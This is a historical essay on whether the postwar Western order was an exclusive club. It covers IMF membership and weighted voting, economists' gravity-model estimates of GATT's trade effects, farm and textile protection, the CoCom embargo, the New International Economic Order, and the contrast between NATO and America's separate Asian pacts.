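Three countries that had joined the IMF left it under communist governments, including Poland and Cuba. Poland withdrew in 1950 and rejoined in 1986, according to Gov.pl's *International Monetary Fund*, a page on the Polish government's website. Poland had joined under a coalition government, and an earlier volume of the IMF's history attributes the withdrawal to the Stalinist government that replaced it. Cuba left the IMF in 1964. It had already left the World Bank in November 1960, according to Verdragenbank's *Articles of Agreement of the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development*, an entry in the Dutch treaty register.

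Czechoslovakia is harder to classify. It changed its exchange rate without consulting the IMF, then refused to provide the required data. The IMF ended its membership on the last day of 1954, and for decades it was the only country the IMF had forced out. This was formally an expulsion, but by the IMF's account, the government had already decided to stop cooperating.

The Fund's treatment of Czechoslovakia in May 1989 was much closer to exclusion. A delegation from Prague, still under communist rule, came to Washington to ask about rejoining. The Fund could not legally oppose an applicant on political grounds, but its staff knew that the United States and other creditors would. The managing director had agreed that the staff should say they needed time, perhaps a great deal, to study the Czech economy. The delegation went home disappointed, and Czechoslovakia rejoined only after the communists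 had lost power. Rules open to every country therefore did not guarantee entry, though communism did not always prevent it, since Romania and Hungary joined while they were members of the Warsaw Pact.

The People's Republic of China was the most important state excluded. The Republic of China had a permanent seat on the Security Council and the fourth-largest quota in the original IMF schedule. After the communist victory in 1949, its government moved to Taipei and kept China's place in both institutions. The new government in Beijing claimed China's place at the United Nations from that year, but the United States led the opposition for two decades. The General Assembly gave Beijing the seat in October 1971. Beijing took over China's membership of the IMF in April 1980 and of the World Bank the following month. A count of members would include China throughout, although in 1950 Taipei governed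 fewer than ten million people and Beijing more than 500 million.

A member could leave the IMF simply by giving notice. Indonesia's notice of withdrawal arrived on 17 August 1965 and took effect the same day, according to the United Nations' *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1965). The same rule applied to the United States. If self-binding depends on commitments that are hard to leave, IMF membership by itself did not bind any state very tightly.

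### Members from outside the club

India, Yugoslavia and most of Latin America were original members of the IMF, which does not fit a simple picture of a Western club. GATT's founders included Chile, Cuba, Lebanon and Syria as well as the five Asian and Latin American countries named in the table, although membership did not guarantee them better access to markets. Yugoslavia's communist government joined the IMF more than two years before Tito's 1948 quarrel with Stalin made him useful to Washington, and the country remained a member throughout the Cold War.

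Most Latin American governments had both seats in the institutions and a defence treaty with the United States, so the region is the best test of the difference between membership and influence. If they also had real influence in the institutions, they belonged to the club, and the club was much less Western than the revisionists suppose.

Eric Helleiner, a political economist at the University of Waterloo, has made the strongest case that poorer countries had influence at the start. In *International Policy Coordination for Development*, Helleiner (2015) counts 32 of the 44 delegations at Bretton Woods as coming from poorer regions, including 19 from Latin America. Each delegation had one vote at the conference. Many older histories instead treat Bretton Woods as a negotiation between the United States and Britain.

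Their influence went back further than 1944. From 1936 the American Treasury, on White's initiative, made short-term loans to Latin American governments whose export earnings rose and fell with commodity prices. In 1939 and 1940 White led the drafting of an Inter-American Bank to lend for development. Congress did not approve it, but he carried its main features into his first plan for the World Bank. His plan for the IMF extended the Treasury's short-term lending to the rest of the world. American officials also insisted on a large conference. Keynes, who led for Britain, wanted the two governments to settle the rules first, and complained that many of the smaller countries would "merely encumber the ground".

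Delegates from Latin America and other poor countries won several changes. A Mexican-led proposal obliged the World Bank to consider development loans equitably alongside loans for postwar reconstruction. Latin American delegates also played a key part in securing a clause that let the IMF waive its normal lending limits when a country had "periodic or exceptional requirements". They had in mind exporters of coffee, sugar or metals, whose income could fall suddenly through no fault of their own.

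They did not act as a bloc, though, and their attempts to gain more power failed. India wanted the Fund's purposes to include helping poor countries use their resources more fully, but Brazil joined the United States in opposing the wording, arguing that this was the World Bank's job. In a preface to the conference transcripts, de Larosière and Hanke report that many of the poorer countries asked for larger quotas, and that the conference debated these requests and voted them down. Egypt's proposal to let regions such as the Middle East choose their own directors also failed.

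Helleiner (2015) notes in *India and the Neglected Development Dimensions of Bretton Woods* that India was the only colony at the conference apart from the Philippines, to which Washington had promised independence. A British official, Jeremy Raisman, chaired the Indian delegation but left Indian delegates to put India's case. The American diplomat Dean Acheson told colleagues that Britain could choose whether to exercise a high degree of control over India. Some months earlier, at a consultation in India, one participant had asked why nobody had called on Indian experts while the British and American plans were being prepared.

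An anniversary article by the World Bank (2019) goes further than Helleiner, saying that an agreement without Latin America's backing "would have been impossible". This may be a fair description of the mood at the conference, but it is legally wrong. The Fund came into being once governments holding 65 per cent of the quotas had signed, and the Latin American quotas totalled less than 6 per cent.

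Latin American governments' influence also faded quickly. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, White and his superior, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau, lost ground to officials closer to the New York banks, which had disliked the Bretton Woods plans. The World Bank's first leaders were slow to make large development loans, especially to countries that had not settled old debts. Washington had begun a programme of public lending in the late 1930s, partly to keep Latin America away from Germany, and it now ended that programme. Helleiner connects this to the region's declining strategic importance after the war. If he is right, Latin American governments had been heard largely because Washington needed them, and their seats did not preserve that influence afterwards.

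### What a vote was worth

Countries had equal votes at the conference, but the IMF weighted votes by quota once it opened. Each member had 250 votes, plus one for every 100,000 dollars of its quota. The United States, with a quota of 2,750 million dollars, had 27,750 votes, and India, with a quota of 400 million, had 4,250. If all 44 countries with a listed quota had joined, the United States would have held 28.0 per cent of the 99,000 votes and India 4.3 per cent, although India had nearly three times as many people.

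The Fund took most decisions by a simple majority of the votes cast. A change in quotas needed four-fifths of the total voting power, so any member or group with more than 20 per cent could block it. The United States could do so alone, while India needed partners with almost 16 per cent. The 19 Latin American countries together had 9.7 per cent and China had 5.8. India, China and the Latin American countries had a combined 19.8 per cent, so a change they all opposed could still have passed with 155 votes to spare. Because quotas determined votes, the United States could also veto any plan to redistribute votes.

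The same arithmetic suggests that Stalin's fear of Western domination was reasonable. The Soviet Union would have had 12.4 per cent of the votes. With Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia it would have had 16.3 per cent, still too little to block a change in quotas, whereas it had a veto in the Security Council. By staying out, it increased every other member's share, raising the American share to 32 per cent and India's to 4.9 per cent. India, China and Latin America together would then have had barely enough votes to block a change in quotas.

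The Soviet absence allowed India to appoint its own executive director at the Fund. At least twelve executive directors ran the Fund's daily business. The five members with the largest quotas each appointed one, the Latin American countries elected two between them, and the remaining members elected five. India had the sixth-largest quota on the list, so it moved into the top five when the Soviet Union stayed away. IMF votes are an imperfect measure of voice, since West Germany and Japan entered in 1952 with smaller quotas than India's but soon had far more regular access to American decision-makers than India did.

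Weighted voting also applied to the waiver clause that the Latin Americans had helped to win. The Fund granted waivers at its discretion, and the countries most likely to need one had the least say over who received one, because the Articles adjusted each member's votes for these decisions. A country lost one vote for every 400,000 dollars of other members' currencies that it had bought, on balance, from the Fund, and a country whose currency others had bought gained votes at the same rate. If India had drawn 100 million dollars, it would have lost 250 votes and the United States would have gained 250.

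The threshold later rose, which preserved the American veto. The current *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* require an 85 per cent majority for any change in quotas. A 2025 chart by MacroScan, an Indian economics website, puts the American share at 16.49 per cent, which is enough to block a change now but would not be under the old four-fifths rule. India, with about 2.6 per cent, would need partners holding more than 12 per cent to do the same. At the World Bank, where votes depend mainly on shareholdings, MacroScan puts the American share at 15.8 per cent, also enough to veto the largest decisions.

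Western states did not need a veto to control ordinary decisions at the IMF, because together they had a majority of the votes. Nine of NATO's twelve founders had quotas in the original IMF schedule. These nine would have held 56 per cent of the votes with the Soviet Union in the Fund, and 64 per cent without it. States outside the Western club had equal votes in the UN General Assembly, but only the Security Council, where five members had vetoes, could issue binding orders on peace and security. Many states outside the club therefore belonged to the order's institutions, but Western states held most of the power over the most important decisions. The main exception was the Soviet veto at the United Nations.

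## Who gained from the trade rules and who was shut out

A poor country's vote at the IMF gave it little influence, but it could still have gained from belonging to GATT. GATT's most-favoured-nation rule required a member that cut a tariff for one trading partner to make the same cut for every other member. Burma could therefore benefit from a bargain between the United States and Britain without taking part in it. If the order was a Western club in trade as well as in security, most of the gains should still have gone to rich Western countries. Economists have tried to measure who gained, and they disagree.

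### How economists measure the effect of a trade agreement

World trade grew by more than eight per cent a year on average between 1948 and 1999, after inflation. GATT need not have caused this, because economies were also growing and transport was getting cheaper. To isolate the effect of membership, economists estimate how much two countries would have traded anyway, usually with the gravity model. The name comes from a loose analogy with Newton's law, since trade between two countries rises with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them. A simplified version is:

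ln(X) = a + b·ln(D) + c·ln(Y₁ × Y₂) + g·Both + h·One + controls + error

X is the value of trade between two countries in a given year, D is the distance between them, and Y₁ and Y₂ are their gross domestic products. "Both" equals 1 if both countries belong to GATT that year and 0 otherwise, while "One" equals 1 if only one does. The controls cover factors like a common language, a shared border or a colonial past, as well as events like oil shocks that affect every country in the same year. The error term is whatever the rest of the formula doesn't explain. The economist estimates the numbers a, b, c, g and h by fitting the formula to the data, and ln is the natural logarithm.

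Because the equation uses logarithms, b and c give the percentage change in trade that goes with a one per cent increase in their variables. If b is −1.12, a one per cent increase in distance goes with about 1.12 per cent less trade. Membership is either 0 or 1, so g has to be converted to a percentage. Adding g to the logarithm of trade multiplies trade by e^g, where e is about 2.718, so the percentage effect is 100 × (e^g − 1). If g is 0.47, e^g is about 1.60, and two GATT members trade about 60 per cent more than two otherwise similar non-members.

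### Whether GATT members traded more

The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced GATT in 1995. For years, most economists assumed that the two had greatly increased trade. The executive summary of Rose (2003), *Do We Really Know that the WTO Increases Trade?*, is one word, "No." The *American Economic Review* published a shorter version in 2004, and most later work on the subject is in some way a reply to it.

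Andrew Rose, an economist at Berkeley, tested whether GATT membership increased trade, using almost 235,000 observations of trade between pairs of countries from 1948 to 1999. Before he controlled for distance and income, two GATT members appeared to trade about three and a half times as much as two non-members. After he did, the coefficient on joint membership was −0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The early members had traded a lot because many were large, rich and close together. Rose then varied the sample and the method, and across 80 estimates the average coefficient was 0.05, or about five per cent more trade.

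Two of his exceptions matter for the club claim. The coefficient of 0.47 in the worked example is his estimate for industrial countries alone, though he did not think the statistical evidence for it was overwhelming. He also found effects of about 80 per cent in 1950 and 90 per cent in 1955, which shrank in the 1960s as GATT expanded and had disappeared by 1970.

Rose suggested that membership made little difference partly because GATT rarely forced poorer countries to lower their barriers. *Does the World Trade Organization Actually Promote World Trade?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research article on his companion study of trade policy, gives Mexico as an example. Mexico's tariffs averaged 6.4 per cent of imports when it joined in 1986 and 7.1 per cent five years later.

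Gowa and Kim (2005), in *An Exclusive Country Club*, come closest to the revisionist position. They found that from 1950 to 1994 GATT substantially raised trade among only five members: Britain, Canada, France, West Germany and the United States. They also found that the currency and trade blocs of the 1930s, which American planners had wanted to break up, still shaped trade after 1945.

Gowa and Kim blame the way members bargained. Until the 1960s, governments negotiated mostly product by product, and a country normally discussed its tariff on a product with that product's main supplier. The resulting cut applied to all members, but it covered a product that a large exporter had chosen. Negotiators could also define the product so narrowly that few others benefited. A 1904 treaty between Germany and Switzerland, for example, lowered the German tariff only on dappled mountain cattle raised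 at least 300 metres above sea level. American negotiators used milder versions of this method. Gowa and Kim note that almost half of the 1,014 tariff reductions the United States agreed to between the wars involved reclassifying goods.

*The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly but Unevenly*, a 2007 paper by Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei, found that industrial countries had cut their tariffs on one another's goods and traded much more as a result. Most developing members had kept their own barriers and gained little. Trade also did not increase in sectors that governments had left protected.

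Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz (2007), in *Institutions in International Relations*, found much wider gains by also counting countries that took part in GATT without being formal members. GATT allowed a member to bring in its colonies, and most colonial powers did so. A colony that became independent could keep trading under GATT rules for years before deciding whether to join. Other countries, including Japan, Switzerland and Argentina, received most of the benefits provisionally while they negotiated entry. None of these participants could vote, but their exports generally faced the same tariffs as those of formal members. With these countries included, two participants traded 43 per cent more with each other than two countries outside GATT did.

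| Study | Years of data | Who counts as inside | Effect when both countries are industrial | Effect for other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 1948–1999 | Formal members and a few of their territories | +60% | −19% when neither is industrial |
| Gowa and Kim | 1950–1994 | Members and the authors' own list of other participants | Large gains among five countries | No comparable gain |
| Subramanian and Wei | 1950–2000 | Formal members | +38% in a 2003 draft | Little for most developing members |
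| Goldstein and colleagues | 1946–2004 | Members, colonies, and de facto and provisional participants | +71% | +45% when one is industrial, +33% when neither is |

### Why the answers differ

The treatment of colonies explains much of the gap between Rose and his critics. When Goldstein and colleagues counted only formal members, their own data also gave a coefficient close to zero. This count treated colonies such as Nigeria as outsiders even though they traded on GATT terms, so outsiders seemed to do nearly as well as members. When the colonies were counted as participants instead, the estimate for two formal members rose to 41 per cent. The critics also added trade figures for 1946 and 1947 from national yearbooks to compare the founders' trade before and after GATT began. Gowa and Kim complained that they had asked for the list of non-member participants and received no reply, so they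 had to build their own and could not be sure the two matched.

An average can also hide large differences between pairs of countries. If GATT greatly increased trade between the United States and West Germany but did nothing for trade between India and Ghana, a single coefficient for all members will be small, because there are many more pairs like India and Ghana. Rose's overall result is therefore compatible with his much larger estimate for industrial countries.

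A harder problem is that some outsiders received the members' tariff cuts too. The United States had older most-favoured-nation treaties with many countries that never joined GATT, and it extended its GATT concessions to them. If everyone faces lower tariffs, comparing members with non-members will show little even where the agreement has increased everyone's trade. Newer studies deal with this by also counting the goods each country both makes and buys at home. A general fall in tariffs then appears as a shift from domestic to foreign goods. Using this method, *On the trade effects of GATT/WTO membership* (2025) finds that membership had large positive effects on trade.

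*On the Heterogeneous Trade and Welfare Effects of GATT/WTO Membership* (Felbermayr, Larch and colleagues, 2022) uses the same approach for manufactured goods and puts the average gain in members' trade between 38 and 101 per cent, with poorer countries gaining more. In its simulations, membership raised members' real incomes by about four per cent on average and lowered those of non-members by about half of one per cent. The loss to non-members gives some support to the idea that the insiders' arrangement harmed outsiders, though the harm was small. But the data begin in 1980, when most colonies were already independent and rich countries had already cut many of their tariffs, so the results are weak evidence about the founding decades.

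The dispute continues. *Decomposing Triple-Differences Regression under Staggered Adoption* (2023), which uses GATT as a test case for a statistical method, describes a 2020 study that fitted the gravity model differently and again found no effect.

The evidence from the postwar decades fits wide but unequal gains better than gains for five countries alone. Goldstein and colleagues found gains even between two developing countries, and they reject the "country club" label for that reason. Yet their estimate for two industrial countries is about twice as large. Colonies also accounted for much of the breadth of the gains. Their trade benefited from rules that a government in London or Paris had accepted for them, but they had no say in those rules.

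Japan had an American security guarantee, and the United States pushed hard for its admission to GATT in 1955. Fourteen members then used an opt-out clause, Article XXXV, to deny it GATT treatment, and the colonial powers among them did the same on behalf of their territories. Japanese exports flourished anyway, but Gowa and Kim cite historians who found that members were still keeping Japan at the edge of the system in the 1970s. In this case the leader was more generous to a newcomer than its allies were.

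### Farm goods and textiles

Gravity studies compare countries inside GATT with countries outside it. They do not show how much more the poorer members would have sold if the tariff cuts had covered the goods they were best at producing. The two largest gaps in coverage were in farm products and textiles, and the United States helped create both gaps.

GATT generally banned import quotas. It made an exception for farm goods if the importing government was also limiting its own farmers' output, a condition that suited American farm policy in 1947. American policy then went beyond the exception. The government kept domestic prices above world prices, which drew in imports. A law called Section 22 required the president to restrict those imports whether or not American farmers were cutting production. In 1951 Congress added that no trade agreement could override Section 22.

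The first countries to suffer were mostly insiders. American dairy quotas hurt the Netherlands, Denmark, Canada and New Zealand, and in 1952 GATT's members authorised the Dutch to retaliate by limiting imports of American wheat flour. The United States kept the quotas, and in March 1955 it obtained a waiver for its Section 22 restrictions. The waiver had no expiry date and lasted four decades.

This episode is among the best evidence for sceptics about self-binding. The strongest member found a rule inconvenient, and the other members waived it. A defender could reply that Washington at least asked for permission and had to report each year on its restrictions, which a state that cared nothing for the rules would not have done. But the waiver made it hard for Washington to demand that others open their farm markets. From 1962 the European Economic Community protected its farmers with import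 levies that rose whenever world prices fell.

These policies also hurt countries outside the club. In 1958 a panel of economists led by Gottfried Haberler reported to GATT that rich countries were holding back poorer countries' exports by protecting their own farmers and taxing products such as coffee and tea. Argentina lost sales of grain and meat. Sugar producers depended on quotas that a foreign legislature could change, and Cuba lost its place in the American sugar market in 1960 after its quarrel with Washington began.

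Cotton cloth was often the first factory product that a poor country could sell abroad, because the machinery was fairly cheap and low wages were an advantage. In 1957 Japan, under American pressure, agreed to limit its cotton exports to the United States for five years, and mills in Hong Kong took over part of the business. John Kennedy had promised help to textile producers during the 1960 election, and as president he needed the votes of their supporters in Congress to pass a law allowing wider tariff cuts. In 1961 his administration arranged a short-term agreement on cotton textiles among the main importers and exporters. A long-term agreement replaced it in 1962, and in 1974 the Multi-Fibre Arrangement extended the restrictions to wool and synthetic fibres.

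Under ordinary GATT rules, a government facing a surge of imports could restrict them, but it had to treat all suppliers alike and might have to compensate them. The textile agreements removed both conditions. An importing country could declare that cheap goods were causing "market disruption", single out the country that sent them, and hold its sales near their recent level. The quotas were supposed to grow by about five per cent a year under the cotton agreement and six per cent under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, but importers often negotiated slower growth for sensitive products.

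Exporters agreed to textile quotas because they expected worse terms if they refused. Established exporters such as Hong Kong also benefited, because a quota guaranteed them a share of the market and kept newer competitors out. Western Europe and the United States used the system against Asian, Latin American and East European suppliers, but not against each other. South Korea and Taiwan faced quotas even though both had defence treaties with the United States. In 1971 the Nixon administration threatened to restrict Japanese textiles under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, and Japan agreed within weeks to limit its exports. Governments removed the last textile quotas only at the beginning of 2005.

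Textile policy therefore divided countries by wages more than by Cold War alignment. Some of Washington's closest Asian allies faced restrictions that an Italian mill owner selling cloth in New York did not.

### The embargo on communist countries

Common trade rules can help countries trade across political divides. *Trade, Political Distance and the World Trade Organization* (2025) finds that when two countries both belonged to the WTO, political differences did less to narrow the range of products they traded, especially between 1995 and 2008. In the early Cold War, membership in GATT, the WTO's predecessor, gave communist states little such protection. Czechoslovakia, a founding member, complained in 1949 that American export licensing discriminated against it. The other members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. Two years later Congress told President Truman to withdraw tariff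 concessions from communist countries, and GATT's members allowed the United States and Czechoslovakia to suspend their obligations to each other under the agreement.

The main restrictions were on what the West would sell. CoCom, the allied committee for strategic exports, began work in Paris in January 1950. By 1953 its fifteen members were all of NATO except Iceland, plus West Germany and Japan. It had no treaty, and for years governments said as little as possible about it. Members agreed on lists of arms, nuclear materials and industrial goods with military uses, and each government enforced the lists through its own export licences. At first there were separate industrial lists for embargoed goods, goods that members could sell in limited quantities, and goods whose sale they only reported to one another.

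Every decision needed unanimity, so Washington could not put a machine tool on the list if Britain objected. Once the tool was listed, a British firm that wanted to sell one to Poland needed an exception, and a single American objection could stop the sale. The United States could also apply pressure outside the committee. It required foreign buyers to get its permission before reselling American equipment, a method it now applies to AI chips. The Battle Act of 1951 required it to cut off aid to any country that knowingly shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, although the president could make exceptions.

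Two cases under that law, one involving an insider and the other an outsider, could test the revisionist claim. In 1952 Denmark delivered an oil tanker to the Soviet Union, and Truman decided to continue its aid. In the same year Ceylon, short of rice and facing falling rubber prices, agreed to trade rubber for Chinese rice. The United States refused to give Ceylon aid until 1956. The cases differ in other ways, since the Danish contract was older than the law, while Ceylon had started a continuing trade with a country whose soldiers were fighting Americans in Korea. Still, Denmark could plead its case as a member of NATO and CoCom, while Ceylon belonged to neither.

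The Korean War also led to harsher trade rules for China than for the Soviet Union. After Chinese troops entered the war in late 1950, the United States banned all trade with China. In 1952 the allies set up a parallel committee, Chincom, whose list of restricted exports to China included about 200 items that they would sell to the Soviet bloc. This "China differential" made less sense after the armistice of 1953, since China could buy many of the goods through Moscow. It also cost Japan, which had traded heavily with China before the war, and Britain, which wanted to protect Hong Kong's trade. In May 1957 Britain announced it would stop applying the stricter list, and most of the other members soon did the same. The American ban lasted until 1971.

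Michael Mastanduno, a political scientist whose *Economic Containment* (1992) is a standard history of CoCom, separates two aims that its members often confused. Economic warfare tries to weaken an enemy's whole economy, while a strategic embargo withholds only goods that would directly help its armed forces. The allies accepted something close to economic warfare during the Korean War. By 1954 Churchill's government was pressing for shorter control lists, and Eisenhower, who was more willing to compromise than many in Congress, agreed to large cuts. From then on most allies wanted a strategic embargo, and American attempts to go further usually caused quarrels.

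The worst quarrel came in 1982. West European governments had agreed to help build a pipeline to bring them Siberian gas. To punish Moscow for martial law in Poland, Ronald Reagan barred American firms' European subsidiaries, and European firms using American technology under licence, from supplying equipment for the pipeline. CoCom had not agreed to ban the equipment. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy objected, and even Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest ally, ordered British companies to honour their contracts. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

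CoCom is the clearest example of a Western club in the economic order, and its members had real influence within it. The United States accepted shorter lists of restricted goods than it wanted, and it could not stop Britain from relaxing controls on trade with China in 1957 or Western European allies from supplying the Soviet gas pipeline in 1982. The governments under embargo had no say, although the controls they faced changed with American strategy. By 1985 the United States wanted China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and CoCom made it easier to sell China many goods that still faced stricter controls when sold to the Soviet Union.

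### The Group of 77 and the New International Economic Order

Newly independent countries complained that they could join the trade system only on poor terms. Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist, argued that the prices of raw materials tended to fall relative to those of manufactured goods, so a country exporting coffee or copper had to sell more each decade to buy the same tractor. Economists still disagree about how far the data support this. If Prebisch was right, equal treatment under GATT would keep poor countries poor, because they needed to build industries before they could compete.

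Prebisch became the first head of the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development, or UNCTAD, where each state had one vote. At the end of its first meeting, in June 1964, 77 developing countries issued a joint declaration and became known as the Group of 77. Its members had different Cold War alignments and included South Korea and South Vietnam as well as neutral India and communist Yugoslavia.

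GATT's members responded by adding a chapter on development in 1965. Under it, rich countries did not expect equal concessions from poor ones, but they were asked to open their own markets only "to the fullest extent possible". The larger concession was the Generalized System of Preferences (GSP), under which rich countries charged lower tariffs on some goods from developing countries than on the same goods from one another. Australia introduced the first such scheme in 1966, and in 1971 GATT's members approved a general ten-year waiver for such schemes, which they made permanent in 1979.

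Economists disagree about whether the preferences increased trade. Rose estimated that they more than doubled trade between the countries involved. Goldstein and colleagues, using fuller records of who received them and when, found that they were associated with about ten per cent less trade. The legal difference between a preference and an ordinary GATT concession is clearer. A member that had promised under GATT to cap a tariff could not exceed the cap without offering compensation or facing retaliation, but a government could withdraw a preference whenever it chose. The American scheme, which began in 1976, excluded most communist countries and members of the oil exporters' cartel OPEC, as well as many textiles and shoes. Congress has since let it lapse several times. In trade, then, the United States made firmer commitments to countries that could bargain for its concessions than to those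 that received them as a favour.

The Group of 77 tried to replace favours with rules after OPEC showed what exporters of a scarce commodity could do. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. Algeria's president, Houari Boumediene, asked for a special session of the UN General Assembly, and on 1 May 1974 the Assembly adopted, without a vote, a declaration calling for a New International Economic Order. Its supporters wanted:

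- a recognised right to nationalise foreign companies and to regulate multinational firms;
- higher and steadier commodity prices, linked to the prices of the manufactured goods that poor countries imported;
- wider tariff preferences, with no concessions in return;
- debt relief, more aid and easier access to technology;
- a larger say in the IMF and the World Bank.

In December the Assembly adopted a Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The United States, Britain, West Germany, Belgium, Denmark and Luxembourg voted against it. One of their main objections was that the charter let a government decide under its own law how much to pay for property it had seized. Many Western economists also thought the commodity plan would miss its target, because higher mineral and grain prices would enrich Canada, Australia and South Africa and hurt poor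 countries that had to import food and fuel. Supporters could answer that the United States and Western Europe had been propping up prices for their own farmers for years.

The programme failed mainly because its supporters' majority was in the General Assembly, which could not order a state to open its market. Producers of copper, bananas and bauxite could not copy OPEC for long either, because buyers had substitutes or other suppliers. Higher oil prices also strained the coalition, because they hurt importers such as India and Tanzania more than they hurt many rich countries. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, offered limited help with commodities and finance, partly to draw the poorest importers away from OPEC.

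Talks in Paris between 1975 and 1977 produced little. UNCTAD's plan for a large common fund to buy up surplus commodities ended as a small fund that did not begin work until 1989. Some former colonies did better in separate talks with the European Community. In 1975 it promised 46 African, Caribbean and Pacific states easier access to its market for most of their exports, as well as payments when their earnings from certain crops fell. At a summit in Cancún in 1981, Reagan declined to reopen general negotiations on terms the Group of 77 would accept. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not pay its foreign debts. Other countries followed, and each debtor had to bargain separately with the IMF and its Western creditors.

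## Why Europe got NATO and Asia got separate pacts

In military matters too, weaker states did better when they faced the United States together. Cohen (2025), in *‘We need allies and collective security’*, counts 22 allies that the United States took on through seven defence pacts between 1949 and 1955. Fourteen of them, Canada and thirteen European states, were in NATO. The other eight were in Asia and the Pacific, where Washington signed five small treaties and one loose regional pact. People call the Asian arrangement "hub and spokes" because each ally was tied to Washington but few were tied to one another.

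A country with an American guarantee but no real voice was still outside the club. Luxembourg sat on NATO's council with the same right to object as Britain. South Korea had 650,000 soldiers by 1954 but no seat on any such council. Indonesia under Suharto received American aid and weapons without a guarantee or a vote. A government could do little to earn a better place if prejudice explains these differences, but rather more if usefulness or bargaining power does.

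### What the treaties promised

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America "shall be considered an attack against them all". Each member must then help by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force. The US Senate did not want an automatic duty to go to war, so even NATO members decide for themselves how much to do.

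The Pacific treaties used weaker wording than NATO's. Each side recognised that an attack on the other "would be dangerous to its own peace and safety" and promised to act according to its constitutional processes, which leaves room for the US Congress to refuse. Japan's first treaty promised even less. Izumikawa, a political scientist at Chuo University in Tokyo, points out that it let American troops help put down disturbances inside Japan but did not clearly oblige the United States to defend the country.

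The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO) looked more like NATO, at least superficially. Only two of its eight members, Thailand and the Philippines, were in Southeast Asia. The others were the United States, Britain, France, Australia, New Zealand and Pakistan.

| Pact | Promise in case of attack | Shared machinery |
|---|---|---|
| NATO (1949) | An attack on one is an attack on all | Council that decides by consensus; from 1951, a joint command under an American general |
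| Philippines (1951) | Pacific formula | Foreign ministers consult |
| Australia and New Zealand, or ANZUS (1951) | Pacific formula | Council of three foreign ministers |
| Japan (1951) | No clear American duty | Joint committee on American bases |
| South Korea (1953) | Pacific formula, for attacks from outside only | American general controls South Korean forces |
| SEATO (1954) | Pacific formula; the United States limited its own duty to communist attacks | Council and headquarters in Bangkok; no joint command |
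| Taiwan (1954) | Pacific formula, for Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores islands | Taiwan needs American agreement to use force, except in self-defence |
| Japan, revised (1960) | Pacific formula, for territory under Japanese administration | United States consults Japan before using bases there for combat elsewhere |

The difference in treaty wording mattered less than the difference in military organization. In the Rio Treaty of 1947, the United States and the Latin American governments had already agreed to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but they set up no joint command. SEATO had nothing like NATO's joint planning and command, and its members carried out any action individually. In 1962 Secretary of State Dean Rusk assured Thailand that the American obligation was "individual as well as collective", meaning that Washington could act without waiting for the other members. This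 reassured the Thais, but it also made the regional pact close to another separate promise. Pakistan learned how little the pact covered when it fought India in 1965. SEATO gave it no help, and Washington stopped arms supplies to both countries.

South Korea had close military ties to the United States, but an American general could stop the South Korean army from marching north, and no South Korean had similar power over American troops.

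### Why many allies in one body constrain a leader more

Suppose Washington wants military bases on terms an ally dislikes. If the two have a separate pact, the ally's main threat is to end the pact, which would normally hurt the ally much more than the United States. Washington can also offer each ally different terms and raise or cut that ally's aid without having to explain itself to the others.

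In a multilateral alliance, an ally can look for other members with the same complaint. A threat against one member worries the rest, and a concession to one is a precedent that others can cite. Where decisions need consensus, even a small member can hold one up. NATO tied its eleven founding members other than the United States to one another, in 55 pairs, as well as to Washington. The American treaties with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan created no ties among those three countries.

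Governments understood this at the time. Canada had reasons to welcome a "North Atlantic" alliance instead of one between North America and Europe. It wanted the Europeans as a counterweight to the United States, and it could present its concessions to voters as concessions to a group. An American defence official worried that copying NATO in Asia would reduce "United States military freedom of action" without a compensating military advantage.

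Leaving a multilateral alliance also does more diplomatic damage than ending a two-country pact. President Jimmy Carter ended the treaty with Taiwan in order to recognise Beijing. He gave the required year's notice, and the treaty lapsed at the start of 1980. NATO members have been able to leave on the same notice since 1969, but if Carter had left NATO when he ended the Taiwan treaty, he would have broken with fourteen more allies.

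NATO's consensus rule applies only to what its members do together, so the United States did not need the alliance's approval to fight in Vietnam.

### Whom American officials saw as equals

The best-known explanation for the two systems comes from Hemmer and Katzenstein's 2002 article *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?*, which argues that American officials saw West Europeans as roughly equal members of their own community. They trusted Europeans with the extra influence that a multilateral alliance would give them, and thought they deserved it. They saw Asians as foreign and inferior, and neither trusted them with that influence nor thought they deserved it. The article draws on social psychology experiments in which people divide gains. They tend to seek the largest total when dealing with members of their own group, but care more about staying ahead when dealing with outsiders.

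The article gives plenty of evidence of American prejudice against Asians. Dean Acheson visited Europe at least eleven times as secretary of state but never found time to visit East Asia. Will Clayton, a former assistant secretary of state, told senators in 1949 that he hoped NATO would lead to a union of countries that shared American ideals of freedom and "that are composed of the white race". A State Department memorandum on a possible Pacific pact warned that joint action by Western countries alone would imply that they regarded Asians as inferiors, "because that is indeed our attitude". Even the Republicans who wanted to put Asia ahead of Europe showed no interest in a multilateral organization there. Many of them had ties to missionary work and thought Asians needed American guidance.

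By contrast, President Eisenhower thought it unnatural for Britain, France and Germany to be secondary powers. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, who had negotiated the treaty with Japan, said he could not contemplate "first and second class powers in NATO".

These quotations show that the prejudice existed, but not what effect it had. Cohen objects that officials who looked down on Asians might just as easily have ignored the region or occupied it. Izumikawa makes the more damaging objection that Washington wanted an Asian alliance with many members. A National Security Council paper of August 1952 favoured a collective pact in the Pacific with Japan as an important member. Another, in December 1954, called for a pact that would include Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Philippines and later link with SEATO and ANZUS. By then the separate treaties were signed or in force, but the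 idea survived into the Kennedy years.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than Izumikawa suggests, because Washington may have wanted a collective pact in Asia without wanting to share control of it. Eisenhower wanted to spend less on defence and hoped Asian allies would supply more of the soldiers for one another's protection, but that does not mean he would have given them a say over American forces. In 1954 one of Dulles's officials advised him to make clear that the pact for Southeast Asia was not a parallel to NATO. Dulles had already tried to stop people from using the name SEATO because it encouraged the comparison.

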